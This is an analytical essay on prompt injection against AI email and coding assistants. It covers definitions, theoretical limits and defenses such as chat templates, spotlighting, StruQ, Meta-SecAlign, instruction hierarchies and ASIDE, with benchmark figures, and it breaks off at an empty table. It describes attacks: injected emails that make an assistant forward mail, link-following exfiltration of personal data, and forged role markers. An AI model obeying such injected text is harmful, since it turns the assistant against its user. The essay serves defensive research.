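Prompt injection looks like a forwarding flaw because an AI assistant's software passes outside text, such as an email from a hotel, to the model, which continues the text as its makers intended. Developers use language models for their ability to follow instructions in ordinary English, and an attacker who writes such instructions is relying on that same ability.

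In his lecture notes, *Secure Input Handling* (2024), Poll observes that input can do no damage while an application passes it around without interpreting it. A parameterized query keeps the database from interpreting a customer's input as SQL. This remedy is harder to apply to the assistant, because the model has to interpret the email to find the check-in date.

The telephone network had a similar problem, which Bruce Schneier describes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). In the 1960s, playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the flaw remained until a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Poll classifies the phone attacks as injection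 without forwarding because callers could reach the vulnerable interface directly.

Schneier thinks that language models have the same flaw but can't be fixed the same way, because users want the data to affect what the model does. He allows that someone may one day find a way to separate data from instructions.

### Looking for the email's node

Applying the parse-tree definition to the hotel errand requires a parse tree for the model's context. The software's layout provides a coarse one, with a node each for the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool result. The hotel's email and an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's correspondence would both fill the tool-result node, so by this tree neither is an injection. An attacker might forge the boundary between two parts of the context, which would be an injection in the old sense, but the attack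 can also work with just a plain sentence inside the email.

A finer tree would have to separate orders to the assistant from everything else. Suppose the hotel writes "Please bring your passport" and "Please confirm by replying to this email". Both are phrased as requests to the guest. Whether the assistant should act on the second depends on what the user wants, which no grammar of English specifies. The developer hasn't written a grammar that settles it, and the model doesn't use one. Because nobody has defined the email's permitted node, the claim that the email stayed within it is neither true nor false. In this sense, glyph was right that prompts have no formal syntax.

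Researchers who formalize prompt injection usually define it by its result. In *SecInfer* (2025), a model *f* receives an instruction *s* followed by data *x* into which an attacker has put a second task. The attacker succeeds if

*f*(*s* ‖ *x*) ~ *r*

where *r* is a response that completes the attacker's task, ‖ joins two texts, and ~ means that two responses have the same meaning. Somebody has to judge whether the meanings match, and the answer depends on the model. An email can succeed against one model and fail against the next, whereas Su and Wassermann can classify a query from its text, its grammar and the origin of its characters. Willison saw the practical consequence in 2022, when he noted that developers would have to start over on their defenses with every new model.

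The tool call that the model writes does have a parse tree, and one can treat the function's name as code and its arguments as values. Ray and Ligatti's main definition still doesn't fit, because it follows characters that a program copies, and a model composes its calls token by token. But they also define a wider fault, code interference, which occurs when changing only the untrusted input can change the code in the output. A different email from the hotel causes interference if it makes the model write `send_email` instead of `add_event`, but not if it changes only the date in the `add_event` call.

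This test gives definite answers, at least if the model's random choices are held fixed, but they match prompt injection poorly. There is interference but no attack when a user asks the assistant to do whatever the hotel's message requires, because the assistant then has to choose a tool according to the message. Ray and Ligatti expected such cases, and give the example of a program that adds a multiplication to its query when a customer wants a balance in another currency. An attack can also occur without interference. If the user has asked the assistant to email a colleague, an injection that changes only the recipient changes only a value.

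### False information and jailbreaks

An email can cause harm without being a prompt injection. If the hotel gives the wrong date, or an impostor does so on purpose, the assistant will put the wrong day in the calendar. It has still carried out the user's request to take the date from the email, and a human secretary would have made the same mistake. Injection is harder to distinguish from false information when the false statement is about the user's wishes. "The guest has asked us to copy you on all bookings" is phrased as a statement, but a model may act on it as if the user had given an order.

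A case from August 2026 shows how easily another kind of attack can be mistaken for prompt injection. Johann Rehberger, who researches prompt injection, reported an attack that got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run harmful code. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, first discussed it as prompt injection. A reader objected that the agent had never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website, and Willison agreed. He now calls it a "confused environment" attack, because files in the agent's environment led to the harm.

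*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) describes jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety rules a model learned in training, while prompt injection overrides the instructions of the application built on the model. A user who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is jailbreaking it. The injected hotel email can work without breaking any such rule, because forwarding correspondence is normal for an email assistant.

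### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, he writes, and parameterized queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what an attacker can do with it.

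In a database, the parser separates instructions from data. Without placeholders, the database receives a single string, much as a model does. In other systems, engineers had to add the separation later. Poll describes how computers came to mark some memory as non-executable, so that data there could not accidentally run as code, and the telephone network needed a new signaling system. The lack of a separation inside today's models therefore doesn't prove that nobody can build one. David C writes that a complete cure "may never" come, but also that the risk can't be mitigated.

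A model can still learn to treat instructions from the user differently from instructions in an email, and developers have made progress with such training. Willison reports two tests from 2026. In one, strangers sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. In the other, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against three newer Claude models in Claude Code, none of which succeeded. The second result can't be credited to the models alone, because Claude Code was also running a feature that screens the agent's actions.

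These results are impressive, but they cover only the attacks those people tried. A parameterized query keeps every possible input out of the query's structure, including those nobody has thought of. Willison, who would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Whether any model could provide a guarantee like that of a parameterized query is partly a mathematical question.

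### The confused deputy

David C's alternative description comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. As Hardy (1988) tells it in *The Confused Deputy*, customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

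This was not an injection by either definition above, because the customer supplied a file name where the program expected one. The failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and used the license to do something the user had no right to do. Hardy notes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler its license. Likewise, an assistant that only reads email becomes more dangerous when its developer adds `send_email`.

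Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A customer could then no longer damage the billing file by typing its name.

Researchers disagree about how well the label fits agents. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) finds a close resemblance, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the agent's version as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Siu and colleagues apply the label only when a user asks for something that the agent may access but the user may not, such as a list of all employees' salaries. The hotel attack does not meet this definition because the user is entitled to send email from the account.

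According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the ambiguity in the classical case is about which party the program is serving, whereas in an agent it is about what the user intended. This difference explains why capabilities alone don't solve the problem. The compiler used separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. The assistant has no such division because one model processes the user's request and the hotel's email together.

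### Separation outside the model

Developers can still enforce a separation in the software around the model, and David C himself recommends such safeguards. For example, Anthropic let Claude's tool for opening web pages open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an injected instruction couldn't send out private data inside a web address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, city and employer. Programmers could find and close this gap, as they could with a faulty parser, and Anthropic did so by removing the exception.

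David C also reports a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the hotel errand, this would rightly take away `send_email`. But it would also take away `add_event`, because the hotel has no right to edit the user's calendar, and the errand would then fail.

A closer counterpart of the parameterized query would fix the call before the model reads the email:

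```
add_event(date=?, title="Check-in, Hotel Aurora")
```

The software would accept only a date from the model that reads the email, and put it in the gap. No email could then change which tool runs, so there is no code interference, although a dishonest sender could still supply the wrong date. This works only if the developer or the user knows in advance which call the task needs. If the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the hotel wants, nobody can write that call until something has read the email.

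## Whether a model's context has an input language

In this errand, a language model reads the hotel's email. A LangSec engineer would ask which emails the model should accept, and then build a recognizer for them. The model itself doesn't help, because it accepts any sequence of tokens up to a maximum length and returns a probability for each possible next token. It does this for a booking confirmation, an injection or a string of random characters, and no sequence causes a syntax error.

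The set of all token sequences up to that length is a formal language, and a very good one by LangSec's standards. It is regular, because a recognizer only has to count tokens, and any two correct recognizers for it agree. But a check that rejects only overlong input gives no protection. The organizers of the LangSec Workshop want input checking to rest on models that "describe precisely what the properties of valid inputs are", and nobody has such a description for the text of an email.

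### Emails that do no harm

The developer wants the assistant to accept any email that doesn't turn it against its user. If *s* is the trusted part of the context and *e* is an email, the wanted language is

*L* = { *e* : after reading *s* ‖ *e*, the assistant does nothing against the user's wishes }

The grammar for dates describes the strings themselves, but this definition describes what happens after the assistant reads a string, as do definitions of prompt injection by its result. Whether a string belongs to the language therefore depends on the model, the rest of the context and what the user wants.

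Chance also matters, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (October 2026) examined agents that write out their reasoning before they act. It found that the decision to follow an injection forms during that reasoning rather than when the agent reads the injection, so testers have to run the same case repeatedly. A usable definition of *L* would therefore require somebody to choose a threshold, such as one harmful run in a thousand.

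Developers do train recognizers for *L*. Such a detector is a separate model that scores untrusted text and blocks whatever scores too high. Developers train it on examples of injections and can check it only against more examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that, at the same low false-alarm rate, a detector called PIGuard catches nearly every injection in BIPIA but misses almost every injected tool result in AgentDojo. Both are standard sets of test cases. An earlier comparison of nine detectors had used BIPIA and found PIGuard effective. If a parser gave such different results, its programmers could consult the format's specification to find the bug, but here each test set is in effect a separate specification of what counts as an injection.

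The lack of a definition goes beyond detectors. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, written by the organizers of a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, states that the field "still lacks shared formal definitions" of security for language models.

### Claims of undecidability

Some researchers give a more fundamental reason why nobody can recognize *L*. In *CBCL*, O'Connor writes that determining whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harmful behavior "requires solving undecidable ...", but does not prove it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, argues that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation, so predicting whether it will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops.

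*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a provider that wants to block programs according to what they do. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gets this right for every program. But Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, because real systems have bounded inputs and limited memory.

This concession matters a great deal for prompts. Suppose the developer fixes the model's weights, its maximum context length and the rule for choosing tokens, such as always taking the most probable one. Anyone with a copy of the model can then run it to find out whether a given email makes it write a `send_email` call. The run always ends, because each step is a finite calculation and the output can't outgrow the context. If the software picks tokens at random, the same calculations give a probability instead of a yes or no.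 If the assistant then fetches another message, the result also depends on that message's contents, but this is missing information rather than undecidability.

Only finitely many emails fit in the context, and every finite language is regular, because a finite-state machine can have a separate path for each string. The set of emails that make this model write `send_email` is therefore regular, like the set of calendar dates. This doesn't help in practice, because there are too many possible emails to list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's, the number of possible 100-token emails has 511 digits.

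Undecidability does become relevant when tools run arbitrary programs. If the assistant had a tool for running code and an email contained a program, whether the email leads to harm could depend on whether the program ever reaches a certain line. No algorithm can determine this for every program if programs have unlimited time and memory. O'Connor notes in a classification of agent protocols that agent frameworks can become Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, when their tools run arbitrary code. The developer could restore decidability by stopping every program after ten seconds, but the assistant would hardly be safer, because a program can delete a mailbox in far less time.

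The larger difficulty is that running the model, even when every calculation is finite, can show that it will send a message to a certain address but not whether the user wants it sent. For the hotel errand, a developer can state the user's wishes as a rule that no email goes out, and ordinary code can enforce it, but nobody has such a rule for a request to deal with whatever the hotel wants.

| Question | Can an algorithm answer it? | Main obstacle |
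|---|---|---|
| Does the model accept this email? | Yes | None |
| How likely is this model to write `send_email` after reading this email? | Yes, by running the model | The cost of the runs |
| Does any email up to a given length lead to that call? | Yes | The number of possible emails |
| Will a program in the email ever delete a file, given unlimited time and memory? | Not in every case | Undecidability |
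| Would the call go against the user's wishes? | Only after somebody defines those wishes | The lack of a specification |

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does hold for bounded outputs. Suppose a filter must block forbidden text even when it is written in a code the reader knows. The model can apply any code the user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows. Any harmless-looking output could then be forbidden text in some code, so the filter must block everything or nothing. More computing power wouldn't supply the missing information about the reader. For an agent, the result matters most where the reader may be an accomplice, as with the `body` of an outgoing email. It matters less for the `date` field, which the user's own calendar parses only as a date. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider could allow only strings from a list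 approved in advance, but this would make the model much less useful.

### What transformers and prompts can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which the representation of each token draws on those of other tokens. According to *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), a single pass through a transformer, which produces one token, can solve nothing harder than problems like checking whether two points in a graph are connected, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length. This limit doesn't apply once the model reads its own earlier output, as it does when it writes out its reasoning.

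With that ability, prompts can literally be programs. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single finite transformer that can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt encodes simple instructions, such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump if the cell holds 0". The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output, from which it can work out the current state. This supports LangSec's premise that input is a program. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited output, and Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer by hand. They did not show that any trained model can reliably execute such prompts.

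Security requires an answer about every possible email, which is much harder to find than the effect of one. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any input at all makes a given transformer accept. Their transformers were encoders, which read a whole text and return a verdict, as a spam filter does. For the idealized encoders common in theoretical work, the question is undecidable. Setting a maximum input length makes it decidable, but still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the maximum is written. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems. Fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, also makes the question decidable, but no algorithm can answer it efficiently in every case.

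Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, reported a result that poses a problem for LangSec. They studied a simplified transformer in which each position draws on exactly one other position at a time. With fixed precision, such transformers recognize only some of the regular languages, the lowest class in the Chomsky hierarchy. Yet the smallest finite-state machine equivalent to one of these transformers can be doubly exponentially larger. Checking whether two of them accept the same language is decidable, but the memory required can grow exponentially with their size.

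LangSec's advice to choose weak languages assumes that they are easy to check. That assumption holds when somebody writes the recognizer as a small finite-state machine, but fails in the worst case when the recognizer is a transformer. A particular trained model could be easier to check.

Limits on computation also affect filters placed in front of a model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch all harmful prompts. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may be contrived.

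### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a theorem about prompt injection. They argue that as long as a model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way, nothing inside the model can guarantee complete protection against it.

Their security property, semantic-faithful control, covers only decisions with authority behind them: whether to refuse, which tools to call, where to route a request and what to store in memory. Write *C*(*s* ‖ *u*) for the probabilities of these decisions after the model reads trusted instructions *s* and untrusted text *u*. The model has the property if, for all instructions and for any two untrusted texts *u* and *u*′ with the same meaning,

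*C*(*s* ‖ *u*) = *C*(*s* ‖ *u*′)

For example, if the hotel sends the same confirmation in English and in German, the assistant must be equally likely to call `add_event` in both cases.

The proof begins with the question of whether a model can tell where text came from. Suppose a judge sees one of the model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the best possible judge errs with probability

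*P* = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of vectors. It is 0 if the sources are indistinguishable and 1 if they never produce the same vector. If TV is 0.98, the judge errs in ½ × (1 − 0.98) = 1% of cases.

A token's first vector comes from a lookup table, so "please" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in the hotel's email. TV is therefore below 1 at that stage. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts and user messages, using the vocabularies of three models. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages.

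Later vectors are mixtures. In an operation called attention, the model computes each new vector from a weighted sum over the tokens it has read, which one can split by source:

new vector = (weighted sum over trusted tokens) + (weighted sum over untrusted tokens)

The assistant needs the email to find the date, so the vector it uses to choose between `add_event` and `send_email` also depends on the email. The email can therefore influence which tool the assistant chooses.

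People can phrase, translate or format a message in endless ways, but developers train the model on a finite number of examples. Correct behavior on those examples doesn't guarantee correct behavior on other messages. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

### How much the theorem proves

The argument about where text came from is a proof only for the vectors in the lookup table. Later vectors also reflect a token's position and neighbors, and a model could in principle keep trusted and untrusted text completely separate. Pant and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and to support this they measured the difference between system prompts and user messages at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The difference rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But their measure, maximum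 mean discrepancy, can be small even when two sources never produce the same vector. The system prompts and user messages also differ in topic and style, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

Even a correct value of TV would be a poor measure of the risk from attacks. A 1% error rate is an average over ordinary text, but an attacker looks for the cases where the judge fails. On the other hand, the overlap might consist entirely of phrases like "thank you", where mistaking the source does no harm. Pant and colleagues extend the formula to an attacker who picks texts to minimize TV. They expect the error to approach 50% as the attacker's resources grow, but they don't prove it.

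The last step of the proof has a logical gap. It goes from the fact that training cannot guarantee the right decision on an untested input to the claim that the model makes a wrong decision on one. A model might behave correctly on every input even if no one can show it. The theorem also assumes that developers rely on training alone, which leaves out proofs about the finished model. If a fixed model with a bounded context has the desired property, one could in principle prove it by checking every input. In practice this would take too much computation, as the work on transformers suggests.

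The definition also does not closely match vulnerability to prompt injection. An assistant that obeyed every order in every email, however phrased, would have semantic-faithful control, because emails with the same meaning would always have the same effect. It would also be completely vulnerable to injection. Another assistant could violate the property harmlessly if it were 99.9% likely to call `add_event` after the English confirmation and 99.8% likely after the German one.

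Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all of them. The injected text changed the length and wording of the replies, but Pant and colleagues accept that this does not violate their property. Attacks published in 2023 provide better evidence. Adding meaningless strings to harmful requests turned several models' refusals into compliance, which demonstrates actual violations, though only in the models tested.

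The theorem doesn't cover systems where software outside the model decides which tools may run, such as an application that commits to the `add_event` call before the model reads the email. Pant and colleagues also exclude models that enforce a separation internally, and recommend building such separations.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar. If the space of prompts is connected, so that one can move between any two prompts without a jump, the wrapper must let through at least one prompt exactly on the boundary of safety. Under further assumptions, it lets through a whole region of unsafe prompts. But real prompts are separate strings, and a filter that replaces dangerous prompts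 with a refusal doesn't keep similar prompts similar. The theorem applies to real prompts only after one fills the gaps between them with imaginary prompts, and the prompt that gets through may be one of the imaginary ones.

### Whether the model is a weird machine

In O'Connor's classification, agents built on language models have a Turing-complete weird machine. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* uses the term for any machine inside the target that crafted inputs can program. The classification is easy to accept under this definition, but the definition doesn't distinguish attacks from ordinary use, because a user who asks for a check-in date also programs the model with text.

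Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gives a stricter definition, which starts from the finite-state machine that the developer meant to build. It treats the real program as an attempt to imitate this intended machine. Some states of the computer correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly on the way from one such state to the next. All other states are weird. A weird machine arises when an attacker gets the computer into a weird state and the program keeps running, so that its normal operations become instructions the attacker can use.

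The software that runs the model does the same kind of arithmetic for an injected email as for any other email and returns valid probabilities, so the injected email doesn't put the software into a weird state. In a later blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien complains that researchers use "weird machine" for surprising computation by things working as designed. Calling the model itself a weird machine is an example of that usage.

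The agent as a whole is a better candidate. Its developer meant to build a machine that reads a message and adds an event, and that machine has no step that forwards private mail to a stranger. Dullien allows the intended machine to be implicit, but also points out that one can't define a flaw without considering what a flawless version would do. A developer could write down the intended machine for a fixed task and decide which contexts correspond to its states, but doing this for a general assistant would require the specification that *L* lacks. Dullien's blog post also excludes attacks that depend on missing authorization, and an assistant that carries out a stranger's orders is close to such a case.

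Dullien argues that an attacker's success depends more on which states the attacker can reach than on how much the machine can compute. The 2017 paper compares two implementations of the same intended machine, a small server that releases a secret only in exchange for the right password. An attacker who can change a single bit of memory can get the secret from the version that stores its data in linked lists, but gains no significant advantage against the version that uses a plain array. In the hotel errand, an assistant without `send_email` is like the array version, because it cannot forward the user's correspondence however much computation an email sets off.

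## Marking instructions and data inside the model

A language model accepts any sequence of tokens, but the software that builds its context can label each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. If the model followed only instructions labeled as the developer's or the user's, an instruction in an email retrieved by a tool could do no damage. Programmers know how to make the labels reliable, but getting a model to treat text according to its label has proved much harder.

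### Chat templates

The labeled format is usually called a chat template. As Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-SecAlign*, an agent gives a library a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The library joins them into one sequence and puts markers between them. Many of these markers are reserved tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that stand for structure and never for ordinary text. A simplified template has this grammar:

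```
context → message context | nothing
message → open role text close
role    → system | user | tool
text    → ordinary text | nothing
```

Here `open`, `close` and the three roles are reserved tokens, and `ordinary` is any other token. The language is regular, and every valid string has exactly one parse, because no text can contain the token that closes its message.

All this depends on the library never producing a reserved token from the text of an email. The library can convert the text into ordinary tokens only, so that a marker's name typed into an email reaches the model as plain letters, or it can delete such names. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) deletes them repeatedly until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into another. Either method works for every possible email. The hotel can't end its own message and start a new one in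 the user's name, just as a customer can't break out of a placeholder in a parameterized query.

A database uses the boundary between instructions and data to decide what to execute. A model turns the role token into a vector, as it does with every other token, and how much that vector affects the output depends on training. For example, the StruQ filter deletes reserved markers, but it also deletes a string that isn't reserved, because the model sometimes treated imitation markers containing that string as real ones. In LangSec terms this is a parser differential, because the model behaved as if the single message produced by the library were two messages.

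The labels can fail without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client running on the model Phi-3-medium, which was instructed never to act on requests in emails. When a friendly email about a team-building event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, the model wrote a call to send one.

### Making the data look different

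A developer who can't retrain the model can still change how the data looks. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, March 2024) describes three ways to do this, each combined with a system prompt that tells the model not to obey anything in the document. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, so the hotel's text might become `Your^room^will^be^ready`. Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which turns `Hotel Aurora` into `SG90ZWwgQXVyb3Jh`.

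One test of delimiters, datamarking and encoding used 1,000 artificial documents, each with an injection that asked the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents without a defense, about 60% of the injections succeeded. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking brought it down to 3.1%, and encoding stopped every injection. But GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on encoded text, whereas GPT-4 handled it well.

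Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the system prompt can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggest a Unicode private-use character, which the application can first remove from incoming text. This makes the marker as hard to forge as a reserved token. Base64 hides the document's English sentences, but the model has to decode the text to summarize it, which makes any instructions readable again. The low success rates therefore show only how 2023 models handled one simple attack. Microsoft (2025) still used spotlighting as one layer of protection, alongside tools that detect injections.

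### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. Write *g*(*s*, *d*) for the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, given instructions *s* and data *d*. Take an extra request *x*, called a probe, and put it once in the data and once in the instructions. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

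where *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, + joins two texts, and the average covers many combinations of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that separates well carries out the probe when it is in the instructions and treats it as plain text when it is in the data, so *D* is large. If the software joins the two parts without a label, both arrangements produce the same string, the model responds in the same way, and the score is exactly zero. Separation therefore requires some kind of label.

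Nobody can compare the probabilities of all possible outputs, so researchers check for a word that is very unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. In one test, the task is to classify the mood of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called, so the word is "murder". The practical score takes the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, and measures how often it is missing when the probe is in the data.

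Suppose a model takes ten such tests. With the probe in the instructions, it gives the telltale word in eight. With the probe in the data, it still gives the word in six of those eight. It leaves the word out in the other two, so its separation score is 2/8, or 25%. Its utility score, which measures how often the model answers probes placed in the instructions, is 8/10, or 80%.

The utility score matters because a weak model can get a high separation score by accident. Among nine models tested in 2024, separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, scored highest, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were in its instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the test data. Additional training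 raised the average separation score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50%.

### Training with separate channels

Sizhe Chen led the work on both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train models to respect the labels. For StruQ, Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on ordinary examples of instructions, data and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In most of the rest, they added an instruction from another example to the data, sometimes after a fake reply, and kept the original answer as the correct one. The model could get the right answer only by ignoring the added instruction. Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the untreated models, but at most 2% of the time after this training. Ordinary answers hardly changed in quality.

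Its successor, *SecAlign* (2024), also trains the model on wrong answers. Each example has a wanted answer *a*, which responds to the real instruction, and an unwanted answer *b*, which responds to the injected one. Training reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the bracket is log 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. Training can keep making the unwanted answer less likely, but never impossible.

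Chen and colleagues found a fault in this method when they applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. On AgentDojo, the trained model completed only 6.2% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could succeed in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked a model trained this way to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, it returned an empty reply.

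Meta-SecAlign, the improved version, puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and uses the original model's answers as training examples. The retrained Llama completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Some of the gain in completed tasks came from fixing unrelated problems with that model's tool calls. The same method cut the success rate of injections against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, from 26.7% to 2.2%.

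Meta-SecAlign also made Llama better at treating commands as text. The model's success rate at rephrasing commands without carrying them out rose from 19.8% to 78.9%. Attackers who adapt to such a defense can still often bypass it, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Instruction hierarchies

StruQ distinguishes two kinds of text, but an agent usually has at least three: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives these sources different priorities, with tool output at the bottom. OpenAI used this method in GPT-4o mini.

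A priority ranking determines which instruction the assistant should follow when two conflict. If the user asks for a calendar entry and the email contains an instruction to do something else instead, the user's request takes precedence. But a hotel's request to confirm by reply doesn't conflict with anything the user said, so a ranking alone doesn't determine whether the assistant should act on it.

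Chen and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them a dummy tool that returned text containing an injection. The table shows how often injections succeeded on AgentDojo, where they call for actions, and on SEP, the separation study's dataset of probes like the crow example. Several techniques were added to make the SEP probes more persuasive.

| Model | AgentDojo | SEP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 99.7% |
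| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 74.6% |

GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o on AgentDojo but more likely to answer a stray question in the data. The label was the same in both tests, but GPT-5 followed it almost always on AgentDojo and less than half the time when the data contained a stray question. Its training may have concentrated on harmful actions, and answering a question about crows is harmless. The commercial systems may also have other defenses, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

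### Rotating the data

The methods so far still give a token the same starting vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data, and Pant and colleagues' inseparability theorem relies on this overlap. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) removes the overlap by changing the model itself. It divides the vector of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. The rotation labels every data token from the first layer on, and no text in an email can remove that label.

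Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contained injections. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models trained with ordinary markers. On the text portion of BIPIA, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. In another test, they gave the injected text unrotated vectors, and the model followed it nearly twice as often. The rotation itself therefore provided much of the protection.

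ASIDE's results also show that a model can contain information about a token's source without being forced to use it. With ASIDE applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy, using only the vectors at the start of processing. The classifier also did better on ASIDE's later layers than on those of the other versions. Yet 41.3% of the injections in one of the StruQ tests succeeded against this model, barely fewer than the 43.3% with ordinary markers.

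Training the model on injections as well might help, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with other defenses. They studied only single exchanges, but even the hotel errand requires the model to read a tool result and then make another call.

### Injection rates in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now publish injection rates in system cards, which report the tests run on a new model. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed because they separate the rates by setting. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from a VentureBeat article on that model. The coding figures for Opus 4.8 come from a later VentureBeat article, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company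 that tests AI models.

| Model | Setting | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
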